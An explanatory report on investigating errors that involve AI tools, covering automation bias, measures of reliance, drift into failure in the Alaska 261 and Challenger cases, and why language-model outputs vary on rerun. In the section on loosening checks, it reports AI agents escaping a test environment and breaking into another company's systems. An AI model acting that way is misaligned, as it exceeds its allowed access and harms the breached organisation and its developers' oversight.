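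Her experience could not show that the tool was more reliable than that. A common rule of thumb in statistics is that after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. If she had checked 200 of the tool's answers and all were correct, the error rate could still be 1.5%, well above either threshold. To rule out a rate of one in 800, she would have to check about 2,400 answers and find no errors.

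Her evidence was much weaker than 200 confirmed answers. She knew about the interactions that the tool had caught, but she would learn of a miss only if she checked or if a patient came to visible harm. People who seldom check a tool will therefore tend to think it is more reliable than it is. Where errors are rare and serious, someone has to measure the error rate over many cases or require checking, as her hospital had done.

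### Goals, knowledge and attention

Goals affect how heavily a person weighs the time and effort of a check against the loss it might prevent. A target for orders per hour makes the time spent checking visible the same day, while the loss from a missed error is usually rare, comes later, and falls on someone else. Personal accountability can change this balance. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a review addressed to the nuclear safety community, cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable missed fewer problems and followed less bad advice. Just having to follow a procedure did not give the same protection. Teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag.

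People estimate how often a tool is wrong from what they know about it. Their main evidence is usually its past success, which has the weaknesses just described, but its reputation matters too. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) summarises research in which people came to see automated systems as highly capable, sometimes more capable than themselves, because of good experiences or reputation alone. An employer's approval improves a tool's reputation, but the employer approved the tool as it was at the time. Fluent wording is poor evidence of accuracy, because a language model can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

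Attention affects whether a person thinks to check an output. According to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, automation bias is stronger when a tool recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis. It is also stronger when the tool does not indicate its confidence in each case. Workload and time pressure contribute to automation bias, but it can occur without them. A later review by Lyell and Coiera found it in people with only one task to do, such as interpreting heart tracings.

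### What people do when the tool is wrong

In a classic experiment on automation bias, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992, *Electronic Checklists*) had flight crews deal with an engine shutdown in a simulator, using either a paper checklist or one of two electronic versions. As Jovchevski and colleagues describe it, the automated checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% followed this advice, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Of those with the paper checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine. The automated checklist therefore accounts for only 50 of the 75 percentage points.

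Mosier and colleagues concluded that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on what it shows about the aircraft's state. They thought that asking crews to perform the steps from memory would have a similar effect. This suggests that crews check less partly because an automatic routine is easy to follow, whether or not a machine is involved. Stein adds that, in the same research programme, some pilots said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine on the basis of a false automated alert, then did so in the simulator. So when investigators use Dekker's substitution test, colleagues who say they would have checked may be wrong.

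A more recent study comes closer to ordinary working decisions. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professional pilots, in four groups of eight, to choose where to divert in three simulated flights. The first group had a table of nearby airports and no AI support. The second had the same table with up to three recommended airports. The third had no recommendations but saw continuous hints, which were coloured highlights marking possible problems at each airport. The fourth had the hints in normal flight and recommendations once an emergency arose. The "AI" was a scoring function that the researchers tuned by hand, with so many criteria that users would find it hard to tell why it favoured an airport.

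In the most relevant scenario, a power failure closed Hamburg about an hour before landing, and the tool favoured Hanover. Hanover is the usual alternative, but every other aircraft bound for Hamburg would be heading there too, and the tool did not take traffic into account. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table. They had earlier shown the same scenario to four other pilots, who raised the traffic problem unprompted.

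| Support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Gave traffic as a reason to go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Only the group given recommendations alone differed significantly from the group without AI (p = 0.02, one-sided test for an increase). Its estimated risk was six times as high, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.92 to 39, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The right-hand column also gives reason to doubt the apparent harm in the last group. As many of its pilots cited traffic as in the group without AI, and two pilots without AI avoided Hanover only because Berlin was closer.

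The pilots had plenty of time and could see all the tool's figures, so neither time pressure nor missing figures explains the result. They presumably knew that a closed airport sends its traffic to neighbouring airports, but a recommendation seems to have made them less likely to think of it. Woods and colleagues call this inert knowledge. In the recommendation group, three pilots set the recommendations aside at first, and two of them were the ones who thought of traffic.

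People who agree with a tool may not have relied on it. In another of the three flights, a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic and the tool favoured Casablanca. Of the 32 pilots, 31 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI support. An investigator who looked only at the AI groups might have credited the tool with a choice that nearly all the pilots would have made without it.

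Medical studies of diagnostic systems and language models have found both gains and losses in accuracy. In a trial that Stein reports, help from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, raised accuracy in assessing chest pain from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. In a randomised study across 13 US states, clinicians diagnosed invented patients. Help from an accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while help from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3. Trainee doctors who interpreted heart tracings scored 57%, but 48% when they used a system that researchers had altered to give wrong answers.

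Stein emphasises that the biased model did more than three times as much harm as the accurate one did good. But the overall effect also depends on how often a tool goes wrong in this way. If gains and losses can be averaged across cases, clinicians would still benefit overall as long as fewer than about one case in five involved the biased model. Patients in those cases could still be harmed, but a rule against relying on such tools would lose the benefits of the accurate model.

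Experience only partly protects people from relying too much on automation. Stein reports that experts are generally less vulnerable than novices but still make this mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2023 mammogram study in which wrong advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and the less experienced were more likely to follow it. However, a 1998 study by Mosier and others found that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation did not flag.

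### Do explanations and warnings help?

In the randomised study of clinicians, having the tool explain its answers so that users could spot bad reasoning achieved little. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, which was not significantly better.

One reason may be that an explanation also makes a tool seem more competent. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this online with 200 people who sorted items by price with an AI's help. Some saw which features had led to each suggestion. People who found the AI more transparent were, other things equal, less likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion. But they also trusted its competence more and saw it as more responsible for the result, and people with either attitude tended to adopt more wrong suggestions. The experiment varied the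 explanations but only measured these attitudes, so the evidence that the attitudes caused the extra errors is weaker.

General warnings do not seem to work well either. Stein cites a systematic review that found automation bias even among people who knew the system was imperfect. In aviation, having pilots experience deliberate automation failures during training works better than only telling them that failures are possible, but it does not remove the bias. The pilots in the diversion study had also heard that the tool considered nothing outside its table.

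People overrely on AI less when they have to form their own view before seeing its answer, according to research reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, but they dislike doing this and get no help while they are thinking. A tool could instead vary how much help it gives. Harvard's engineering school describes experiments led by Zana Buçinca in which 316 and then 964 people chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. The system learned when to show a full recommendation, when to give a partial explanation and when to withhold its answer. People using the version trained for accuracy made significantly more accurate decisions than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. The participants were online volunteers or paid workers, so it remains to be seen whether clinicians would accept a tool that sometimes withholds its answer.

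Whether a person's own reasoning has just failed also matters. In *Sensemaking and AI*, di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) gave people a reasoning task and an unexpected, unexplained suggestion from an AI. People whose own approach had just failed unexpectedly were more likely to accept the suggestion blindly, and also more likely to work hard at explaining it. It is sensible to give outside advice more weight after a mistake, but some people who were recorded thinking aloud tried to work out why the AI might be right while neglecting other clues in the task that they could have used to judge the suggestion.

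### Relying too often, or in the wrong cases

Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this definition leads to contradictions. In studies, people working with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet most of the mistakes in these studies come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they rely on it too much.

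Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. Cases of agreement do not count, because nobody can tell whose answer the person followed.

In an invented example of how the framework works, a pharmacist decides whether each pair of drugs interacts before she sees an AI tool's answer, and her answer differs from the tool's on 100 orders. The tool is right on 57 of the 60 orders that use generic drug names, but on only 13 of the 40 that use trade names.

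| How she settles the disagreements | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 30 |
| Always follows the tool | 70 |
| Follows the tool on generic names only | 84 |
| Follows it on 80 orders, chosen as well as possible | 77 |
| Follows it on 80 orders, regardless of the type of name | 62 |
| Follows it on 60 orders, regardless of the type of name | 54 |

Her best possible score is 84, at a reliance level of 60%. Suppose she follows the tool on 80 orders, regardless of the type of name, and gets 62 right. Someone who followed it equally often but chose the cases perfectly would get 77. The 7 points between 84 and 77 are her reliance loss, from following the tool too often. The 15 points between 77 and 62 are her discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the 14 points between the best possible score and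 the better of the two fixed policies (84 − 70) to compare experiments with different scoring.

The example shows the same contradiction. Of her 38 mistakes, 24 come from accepting wrong answers, so by the usual definition she mostly relies too much. Yet she would score 70 instead of 62 if she followed the tool every time. If a warning made her more suspicious and lowered her reliance to the ideal 60%, but didn't help her choose which answers to accept, her score would fall to 54.

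Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and others had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even choosing perfectly when to follow it would barely have improved on following it every time.

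The best possible score in these reanalyses is uncertain. In the main calculations, Guo and colleagues treated the data as the complete truth about when the AI succeeds. This makes an ideal chooser look better than any real one could be and can inflate the discrimination loss. They report that a more cautious method, which groups similar cases, supported their conclusions.

They suggest that explanations should help people recognise where a tool tends to fail, which is also what the pilots in the diversion study wanted. According to Zhang and colleagues, the pilots seldom asked how the AI worked, but more than half wanted to know exactly what it took into account, such as whether the flying time to an airport included the approach.

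An investigator can rarely apply the framework to a single decision, because a reliance level describes many decisions and the person may have formed no view before seeing the output. The ideal score is also an unfair standard for an individual, since it assumes complete knowledge of when the tool succeeds. But past cases can show whether staff accepted the tool's answers everywhere or had learned where to doubt them. If they had not learned this, the next step is to find out whether anything they could see distinguished good outputs from bad ones. The pharmacist with the antibiotic saw the same green line whether the output was good or bad.

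### Is complacency an explanation?

Investigators often say that someone who accepted a wrong output without checking was complacent. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that people treat as a scientific explanation. They object that it replaces one label with another without breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute it, and that people extend it to situations it was never meant to cover. The explanation can also be circular, as when an investigator says a pharmacist did not check because she was complacent, then cites the missing check as evidence of her complacency.

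Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to this paper and a related one. They defended three other concepts that the critics had also attacked: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that many experiments show researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and that the concepts help predict performance but are distinct from it. Complacency is not one of the three, so the reply supports it only to the extent that complacency results from too much trust, a connection Parasuraman and Manzey made in 2010.

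Evidence could refute the claim about trust, and tests of it have had mixed results. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an early study by Skitka and others in which all the relevant information was easy to reach. Believing that computers make better decisions strongly predicted following their bad advice. The relationship was fairly weak in a later study, and Skitka and colleagues concluded that attention and effort matter more than belief in the computer when information is harder to obtain.

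The critics are still right about most accident reports. In an experiment, researchers can measure trust separately from the failure they want to explain, but an investigator often has only the failure. To use the word "complacency" fairly, an investigator would need separate evidence, such as records showing the pharmacist used to open the drug reference and had stopped. Even then, the hospital would learn more from finding out why she stopped than from calling her complacent.

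"Automation bias" has a stricter meaning because it requires contrary information. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which people follow a system without consulting readily accessible evidence against it, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence, except when an unreasonable workload causes the error. But evidence can be readily accessible without being observable. To call the pharmacist negligent, an investigator would also have to show that something gave her a reason to look, or that she knew of the rule and had time to follow it.

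### Reasonable reliance and ignored evidence

Contrary evidence matters because it raises the chance that this particular output is wrong. The insurance clerk's tool misreads 1% of forms. Suppose the total on the screen doesn't match the listed items for half of the misread forms, but for only 2% of the others. A mismatch then raises the chance of a misreading from 1% to about 20%. A check now saves about $81 on average and costs $10, so a clerk who sees the mismatch and ignores it has made a poor decision.

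However, if the software also produced a mismatch on 40% of the forms it read correctly, the chance of a misreading would rise only to about 1.2%. A check would save about $5, so ignoring the mismatch would be reasonable. An investigator therefore needs to know how often a warning sign appeared when nothing was wrong. The tool's log may show that the clerk had seen the same sign hundreds of times before without consequence.

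Following a tool against one's own judgment can also be right. In the invented example, the pharmacist should have followed the tool on all 60 generic-name orders, even though it contradicted her every time. A claim that someone showed what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias therefore needs evidence that the person should not have given the tool more weight than their own judgment in that kind of case.

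By this standard, the pilots in the engine simulation had good reason to check. Indications in the cockpit contradicted the tool, looking at them took little time, and shutting down a working engine could be disastrous. The diversion pilots had no contrary evidence on the screen, but they knew that the tool had limited information, had time to spare and could have asked air traffic control about Hanover. Relying on the tool was a poor choice in both cases, but so many trained people made it that the explanation probably lies in the design of the tool and the task.

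The insurance clerk was not told that the model had changed, so it was reasonable to keep relying on the tool even though it was no longer reliable enough. The pharmacist's case is less clear. Under the figures assumed above, the hospital's rule was right and she should have checked. But she could see nothing that distinguished this order from the others, and with a queue of thirty, each check would have delayed more work.

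Sometimes people can see evidence against an output but have no useful way to check it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American operators of the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators had noticed that some of the system's displays were incorrect. Stein reports that conditions made it hard to verify a classification independently, and that training had not sufficiently emphasised doing so. When a check is unlikely to catch an error, skipping it is the better choice under the inequality, however unreliable the system is. But the inequality compares only checking with accepting, and someone who has reason to distrust an output and no good way to check it may do better not to act on it.

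## How can a series of reasonable decisions end in failure?

By the time the insurance clerk decided whether to check a form, other people had already chosen the tool, set the workload and decided how much checking the company would pay for. Sometimes none of those earlier choices looks bad either. Drift into failure is gradual movement towards an accident through small steps, each of which looked acceptable when someone took it. In a case of drift, investigators can't point to a gross error to explain the outcome. They have to apply the question of local rationality to each step and ask why it made sense to the people who took it, who often never met each other.

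### Alaska Airlines flight 261

On 31 January 2000, flight 261, an MD-83 airliner flying from Mexico to San Francisco, dived into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. On an MD-83, a long screw called the jackscrew turns inside a fixed nut to set the angle of the horizontal tail. The nut is softer than the screw and wears first, so mechanics have to grease the assembly and periodically measure the play between the two. On flight 261, the nut's threads had worn thin and sheared off, and the pilots lost control of the tail.

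Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, uses the crash as his example of drift. In his account, the greasing interval rose from 300 flight hours to about 2,550, and the interval between wear checks rose from 2,500 to about 9,550. Both grew in small steps, with the agreement of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The maintenance history that the NTSB assembled is less tidy:

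| Year | Greasing interval at Alaska | Wear-check interval at Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 hours | 5,000 hours |
| 1987 | 500 hours | 5,000 hours |
| 1988 | 1,000 hours | 26 months (about 6,400 hours) |
| 1991 | 1,200 hours | 26 months |
| 1994 | 1,600 hours | 26 months |
| 1996 | 8 months (about 2,550 hours) | 30 months (about 9,550 hours) |

The 300-hour figure comes from 1964 certification papers. The manufacturer's planning documents for airlines specified 600 to 900 hours, so Alaska started within that range and in 1987 greased the part more often than the documents required. Alaska also never used a 2,500-hour interval for wear checks. From 1985 to 1996, its greasing interval grew by a factor of 3.6 and its wear-check interval nearly doubled. These changes are large, but only about half the size Dekker's figures imply.

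### What people could see in 1996

In July 1996, Alaska changed the greasing interval from 1,600 hours to eight months. Greasing takes an aircraft out of service, so the airline had a reason to do it less often. The manufacturer had also just extended its recommended interval to 3,600 hours, and according to the NTSB, the FAA inspector responsible for Alaska accepted the change because of the manufacturer's document. Alaska's new interval was about 1,000 hours shorter than the manufacturer's, so it probably looked cautious to both the airline and the inspector.

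Neither side had an evident reason to ask where the 3,600 hours came from. The industry committee behind the figure had not considered the earlier advice of 600 to 900 hours. It had extended the intervals for a whole package of tasks without analysing each one, and the manufacturer's design engineers did not know about the change.

Three months earlier, the wear check had become less frequent as a side effect of a change to Alaska's main periodic inspection, the C check. The airline measured jackscrew wear at every second C check, and it wanted to do C checks every 15 months instead of every 13. To support the request, it gave the FAA the maintenance histories of five aircraft. The staff who reviewed them were careful enough to identify two other tasks that needed to stay at shorter intervals. But they were looking at faults found during C checks, and the jackscrew had no significant history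 of faults. The NTSB believed that the airline and the FAA had treated this absence as sufficient justification for measuring wear less often. Yet mechanics did not have to record a wear reading that was within the limit, so the history would have shown no faults even if the nuts were wearing quickly.

Measuring the interval between wear checks in months also hid how much it had grown. It rose by 15% in months, but by about half in flight hours, because Alaska's aircraft were flying more hours each month. The manufacturer advised a check every 30 months or about 7,200 hours, whichever came first. Anyone who checked only the months would have found that Alaska complied, but the interval was now more than 2,000 hours over the other limit, and wear depends on hours. Anyone could have calculated the hours by multiplying the months by the hours flown per month, but they were hard to see in a proposal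 to add two months to a C check.

The official verdict was much harsher. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reports the board's finding that the FAA had repeatedly allowed longer intervals without good reason. The acting chairwoman said it had "failed miserably". The inspector did have a reason for the 1996 greasing decision, though a poor one. For those of 1988, 1991 and 1994, the NTSB could not establish what justification Alaska had offered, if any. Dekker writes that each decision was locally rational, but he is assuming it for those three, because nobody can reconstruct what the deciders knew from a list of intervals.

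### Visible savings and invisible risk

Dekker attributes the direction of drift to an imbalance in feedback. An airline can immediately measure the time and money it saves with a longer maintenance interval, but nobody sees that the change also uses up some of the safety margin.

The MD-83's safety margin included the ability to survive a missed greasing. If mechanics miss one, the jackscrew goes 2,000 hours without fresh grease on a 1,000-hour schedule and 5,100 hours on a 2,550-hour schedule. As long as they do every job properly, the longer schedule seems just as safe and costs less. The jackscrew from flight 261 showed no sign of adequate greasing at the last scheduled date, and Dekker suggests that it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without any. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, a page of lessons from the crash, adds that dried residue had plugged the passage that carries grease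 to the threads.

Each success then becomes the starting point for the next step. Three weeks after the crash, Alaska attributed its long greasing interval to "demonstrated reliability", according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). By that reasoning, three uneventful years at 1,200 hours supported a move to 1,600, and two more at 1,600 supported a move to 2,550. But those years showed only that the part had not failed yet, and gave little indication of how much thread was left.

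The wear readings could have shown that. At the aircraft's last wear check, in September 1997, mechanics first measured 0.040 inches of play, exactly the limit. They measured again, got 0.033, and returned the aircraft to service. The aircraft had flown about 17,700 hours, and the manufacturer had originally expected 0.0265 inches after 30,000 hours, so even the lower reading showed faster wear than expected. But the mechanics' task was to check whether the reading was within the limit, and it was. Nobody had to keep the readings, so nobody could compare this one with those from 1993 and 1995 to see how fast the nut was wearing. The next check was due in March 2000. If Alaska had followed the manufacturer's limit on flight hours between checks, it would have checked again at least 1,800 flight hours before the crash.

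An incident reporting system would probably not have revealed the problem either because, as Dekker points out, people report what seems abnormal. The mechanic who last greased the jackscrew said that such jobs were usually done in the evening, outdoors, from the basket of a lift truck. He wore a head lamp and reached in through panels barely large enough for a hand. He normally worked this way, so he had no reason to report it.

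### Warning signs that became normal

Unlike Alaska's staff, NASA's engineers had warning data before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, and they discussed it openly. For years, hot gas had been eroding the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The seals failed on a cold morning, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members.

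In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concludes that each decision to keep flying the space shuttle made sense to the engineers and managers who made it. The warnings were often mixed, because a flight with O-ring erosion would be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Some warnings were weak, because they arose in circumstances so unusual that a repeat seemed unlikely. Others became so frequent that they looked normal. Vaughan calls the result the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from expected performance because nothing bad has followed. NASA still cared about safety and halted flights for faults that looked plainly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct.

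Senior reviewers did not correct the engineers' view, because they depended on the engineers for their information. Each assessment that the erosion was tolerable went up the hierarchy and became the basis for the next one. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the way NASA divided its work obscured how serious the problem was, even though nobody was hiding it.

On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in the cold but were overruled. An investigator who studied only that evening would miss an earlier change that Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop one had to prove that it was unsafe. The earlier flights and the pressure of the launch schedule explain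 that change.

The presidential commission on Challenger blamed a flawed decision-making process, and NASA transferred some of the managers responsible while others retired early. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia, after years of accepting damage from falling foam in much the same way. Vaughan takes this as evidence that the pressures on NASA remained after those managers left their posts. But it is not a clean test, because the commission had also asked for an independent safety office with authority over all of NASA's safety staff, and NASA never gave the new office that authority.

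### How checks on an AI tool can loosen

An organisation that relaxes its review of AI outputs faces the same imbalance, because it can easily count the hours it saves but not the errors it no longer catches. Barkett and colleagues argue that the companies developing AI are already drifting, because each system they release without a catastrophe lowers the standard of evidence for the next. They cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that containment failed, but not that OpenAI had loosened its checks beforehand. Their argument also relies mainly on comparisons with past disasters, and it concerns AI developers more than the organisations that act on AI outputs.

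In an invented example of how drift could work in such an organisation, the insurance company from earlier starts by checking every form its AI tool reads, then loosens the checks twice. As before, the tool misreads 1% of forms. Checking a form costs $10, and checks catch 80% of misreadings, saving $500 for each one caught.

| Decision | Evidence the decider had | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, the claims manager orders a check of every form | None about this tool | 20,000 checks in six months find 160 misreadings |
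| In month 6, she switches to a random 5% of forms | The checks cost $200,000 and saved $80,000 | 2,000 checks in a year find 16 misreadings, the same rate as before |
| In month 18, a new director switches to forms that the tool flags as doubtful | In a trial, the flag marked 15 of those 16 misreadings, and only 3% of all forms | Nobody opens an unflagged form |

Both changes made sense under the checking calculation. The director's case was especially strong because the random sample cost $20,000 a year and saved $8,000, while checking the flagged forms would cost about $12,000 a year and, if the trial was representative, save about $150,000.

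The director, who had not been there when clerks read everything, compared her proposal with the 5% sample she had inherited. The sample looked wasteful as a way to catch errors cheaply, but it was also the company's only way to find errors the tool did not flag. The trial could not show how well the tool would flag new kinds of error, because all 16 misreadings came from forms already in use.

In month 20, the company introduces a two-page claim form, and the tool skips the second page without flagging the omission. About 500 of these forms arrive each month, and in a fifth of them the second page would have changed the decision. A random 5% sample would have included about 25 of these forms in the first month, with a 99% chance of catching at least one wrong decision. Without one, the company gets about 600 claims wrong over six months before a customer disputes a refusal.

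Suppose the investigator reconstructs only the last decision, when a clerk sent that refusal without opening the form. The tool had raised no flag, company policy told her to open only flagged forms, and her colleagues did the same. This account would be true and would explain her decision well. It might lead to an instruction to read second pages, which would prevent a repeat of this error but leave the company just as exposed to the next error the tool failed to flag.

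The decision in month 18 was more important, and the year of sampling before it explains why it was made. To reconstruct that decision, an investigator would need the sample results, the trial of the flag and the director's proposal, if the company had kept them that long. These would show that the director measured how well the flag caught known errors, and that nobody asked how the company would learn about unknown ones. They would also suggest a better remedy than the instruction about second pages. The company could have kept the random sample alongside the flags for $20,000 a year.

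### Is drift only a pattern in hindsight?

Investigators look for drift after accidents. Many organisations lengthen intervals and relax checks without having an accident, and few people study them. The FAA describes adjusting maintenance intervals as normal practice and says Alaska's extensions were not considered unusual. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how these dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure".

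Dekker makes the difficulty worse by claiming that all open systems are continually adrift. If safe organisations drift too, drift alone cannot explain why one of them had an accident. The paper *Drifting into failure* (2014) describes the risk that builds up before accidents as "essentially unrecognised", and a risk that nobody recognised is easy to read back into almost any history. Dekker's account of flight 261 shows how this can happen. He started at 300 hours and missed the year in which Alaska greased more often, which produced a steeper and smoother slope than the records support. He had criticised the investigators of the Cali crash for a similar fault.

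The steps could be seen without hindsight, though, because Alaska's records dated each one. Anyone with access to those records could have drawn up the table of intervals in 1999. Hindsight may add the belief that the steps led towards danger. Loosening a standard is often reasonable, because first standards tend to be guesses. The manufacturer raised the permitted play in the jackscrew to 0.040 inches in 1967, but only after full-scale tests. In 1996, nobody analysed how a longer interval would affect the nut. It would therefore be more useful to define drift as loosening a safeguard without measuring the margin it protects. An investigator could look for that in an organisation that has never had an accident.

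Comparing operators of the MD-80 family, which includes the MD-83, gives a rough test of whether such loosening does harm. After the crash, the FAA ordered every operator to inspect its jackscrews. According to the trade magazine AVM, the inspections found two more aircraft with severely worn nuts, both belonging to Alaska. The Seattle Times reported that many other airlines had been greasing the part more often. This supports the view that Alaska's maintenance had become riskier, but it does not show that the maintenance intervals were the cause, because Alaska's aircraft also shared the same mechanics and a home-made tool for measuring wear. The NTSB also found that one other operator went even longer between wear checks.

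Earlier figures also suggested that more frequent greasing did not always mean less wear. In a survey that the manufacturer reported in 1991, operators of the older DC-9 greased the jackscrew every 1,329 hours on average, and MD-80 operators every 804 hours, yet the DC-9s had slightly less wear per flight hour. The survey compared different aircraft and gave only averages, so it can't settle how greasing affects wear, but it could have reassured an airline considering longer greasing intervals.

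In a better test, researchers would choose airlines before anyone knew how they had fared. They would record every change of interval and whether the airline had measured its effect on wear. Some years later they would compare how worn the nuts were, since crashes are too rare to compare. The case for drift would be much weaker if the nuts were no more worn at airlines that had extended their intervals without measuring the effect than at the others.

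The same test would be easier to run on AI review, since a single team can process thousands of outputs a month. Researchers could follow many teams from the day they adopt a tool, record what share of its outputs they review, and have outsiders check a random sample of the outputs they accept. If the drift account is right, teams that give up random checks should miss more errors, especially after the tool or the work changes. Teams with the easiest work might relax their checks first, which would make relaxing look safer than it is. To avoid this, the researchers should randomly assign which teams relax their checks and when.

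## Why can an AI output often not be produced again?

After the Royal Majesty ran aground, engineers could break the antenna connection on another receiver of the same model and see what the ship's officers had seen. But an AI system often gives a different answer on a rerun, when someone puts the same or a similar request to it after the event. The configuration may have changed, which includes the model version, instructions, settings, conversation, retrieved documents, connected tools and anything else that shaped the output. Even with the same configuration, the answer can differ because a language model's choice of words depends partly on chance.

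### Chance

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every token it could write next, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favour high scores. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

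Suppose an AI tool has written "The risk of bleeding is" and only three words could come next. "High" has a score of 2, "moderate" a score of 1 and "low" a score of 0.

| Temperature | "high" | "moderate" | "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At a temperature of 1, about one user in eleven would read that the risk is low, and an investigator who reran the model would probably get a different word.

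Small chances of a difference also add up over a whole answer. If a rerun had a 99% chance of matching the original at each of 200 tokens, it would reproduce the full text only 13% of the time. Many of the differences would be harmless changes of wording, but some could change the meaning, such as "low" in place of "high".

Computers usually generate these draws from a starting number called a seed, so someone who kept the seed could repeat them. Repeating the draws would reproduce the answer only if the model's scores also came out the same, and often they do not.

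### Different answers at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. This removes the random draws, but in practice the same request often still gives different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the problem to the way computers add numbers.

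Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model's scores come from a very large number of such additions.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the order in which a language model's additions are done depends mainly on how many requests the server is processing together. Servers combine requests from several users into a batch. When a batch is small, the software may split each sum among more cores to keep them busy, which changes the order. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A common earlier explanation was that a processor's cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. The lab rejects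 this for the ordinary running of language models, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

The resulting differences in the scores are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adopts the same explanation and extends Thinking Machines Lab's fix to SGLang, a program for running language models.

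Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Even a user who had originally received the most common answer would have had only about an 8% chance of getting it again, word for word, in a single rerun.

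Both birthplaces are correct, however. Thinking Machines Lab counted texts that differed in wording, so the experiment does not show how often the meaning changed. The lab also ran the model with reasoning turned off. A model that writes a long passage of reasoning before its answer has more opportunities to diverge.

The fix is software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. An improved version took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the standard software. Thinking Machines Lab had not seriously tried to optimise it, so the slowdown may shrink.

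The fix must also be running when the system gives the original answer. If a developer switched it on only after an accident, reruns would all produce the same answer, but it might not be the one the person saw.

### Changed and withdrawn models

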